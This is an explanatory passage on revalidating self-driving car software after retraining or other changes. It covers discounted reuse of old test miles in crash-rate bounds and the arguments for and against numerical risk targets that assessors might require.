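A UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh validation and a controlled update. The sum over scenarios helps show which existing evidence the tester can keep after retraining.

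| Change | Usually still valid | Needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New planner | Perception error model, most scenario frequencies | Collision probabilities; a new search for failures |
| Retrained perception network | Most scenario frequencies | Perception error model, then collision probabilities |
| New city | Braking tests, some perception tests | Scenario list and frequencies, local signs and vehicles, human benchmark |
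| New sensor | Most scenario frequencies | Perception error model, weather and attack tests, collision probabilities |

If cut-ins happen three times as often in a new city, the example rate rises from 4 to 12 per 100 million miles with no change in the software. If local drivers also leave smaller gaps, the collision probability rises too. The tester can estimate the new probability by reweighting old rollouts if they include enough small gaps.

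Old miles are harder to reuse, because they measure the whole system at once. One approach counts them at a discount. If neither version has had a certain kind of crash, the 95% upper bound on the new version's rate is

$$\lambda < \frac{3}{N_{\text{new}} + a\,N_{\text{old}}}$$

where *a* runs from 0 (old miles are worthless) to 1 (the two versions are equally safe). With 10 million new miles and 200 million old ones, the bound is 30 per 100 million miles if *a* is 0, 2.7 if it is 0.5 and 1.4 if it is 1. The choice of *a* changes the answer about twentyfold, so the tester needs a reason for it.

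Running the old and new versions on the same recordings can help justify a value for *a*, the weight given to miles driven on the old version. If the two choose the same path in all but 500 of a million recorded encounters, the tester can examine those 500 in closed-loop simulation and has grounds for a fairly high *a*. But old miles should count for little in any scenario where the new version behaves differently, even if the average difference is small. For example, the miles that Waymo's cars drove on earlier software could not have revealed the school bus fault that arrived with the August 2025 release.

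### For and against numerical targets

Without a numerical target, "unreasonable risk" means whatever the assessor is willing to accept, and two assessors could reach opposite decisions on the same car. A target also makes disagreements more useful, because someone who doubts the figure of 4 collisions per 100 million miles has to say whether the frequency or the collision probability is wrong, and either can then be measured again. If the company has published the figure in advance, crashes on the road can show that it was wrong.

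The main objection, which applies to all rare crashes, is that nobody can confirm the figure in time. In the cut-in example, confirming it would take 75 million miles without such a collision, so before release the figure depends almost entirely on the simulation and its assumptions.

A target also gives the company a reason to make choices that favour its system. It can narrow the definition of a collision, leave out difficult scenarios or pick a base distribution with fewer dangerous situations, and each choice may look reasonable by itself. A total rate can also hide behaviour that better performance elsewhere should not excuse, such as driving past children getting off a bus.

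These objections are good reasons not to approve a car because of its risk estimate, but they don't give an assessor much reason to stop asking for one. The assessor can require the estimate to include its range and the largest contributors to the risk. The assessor can also set separate conditions on the car's behaviour and on the risk to each group, which the car must meet however low its total risk is. When the claimed rate is far too low to check against road data, the assessor should treat it as a result about the simulator and ask what would have to be wrong for the true rate to exceed the limit.
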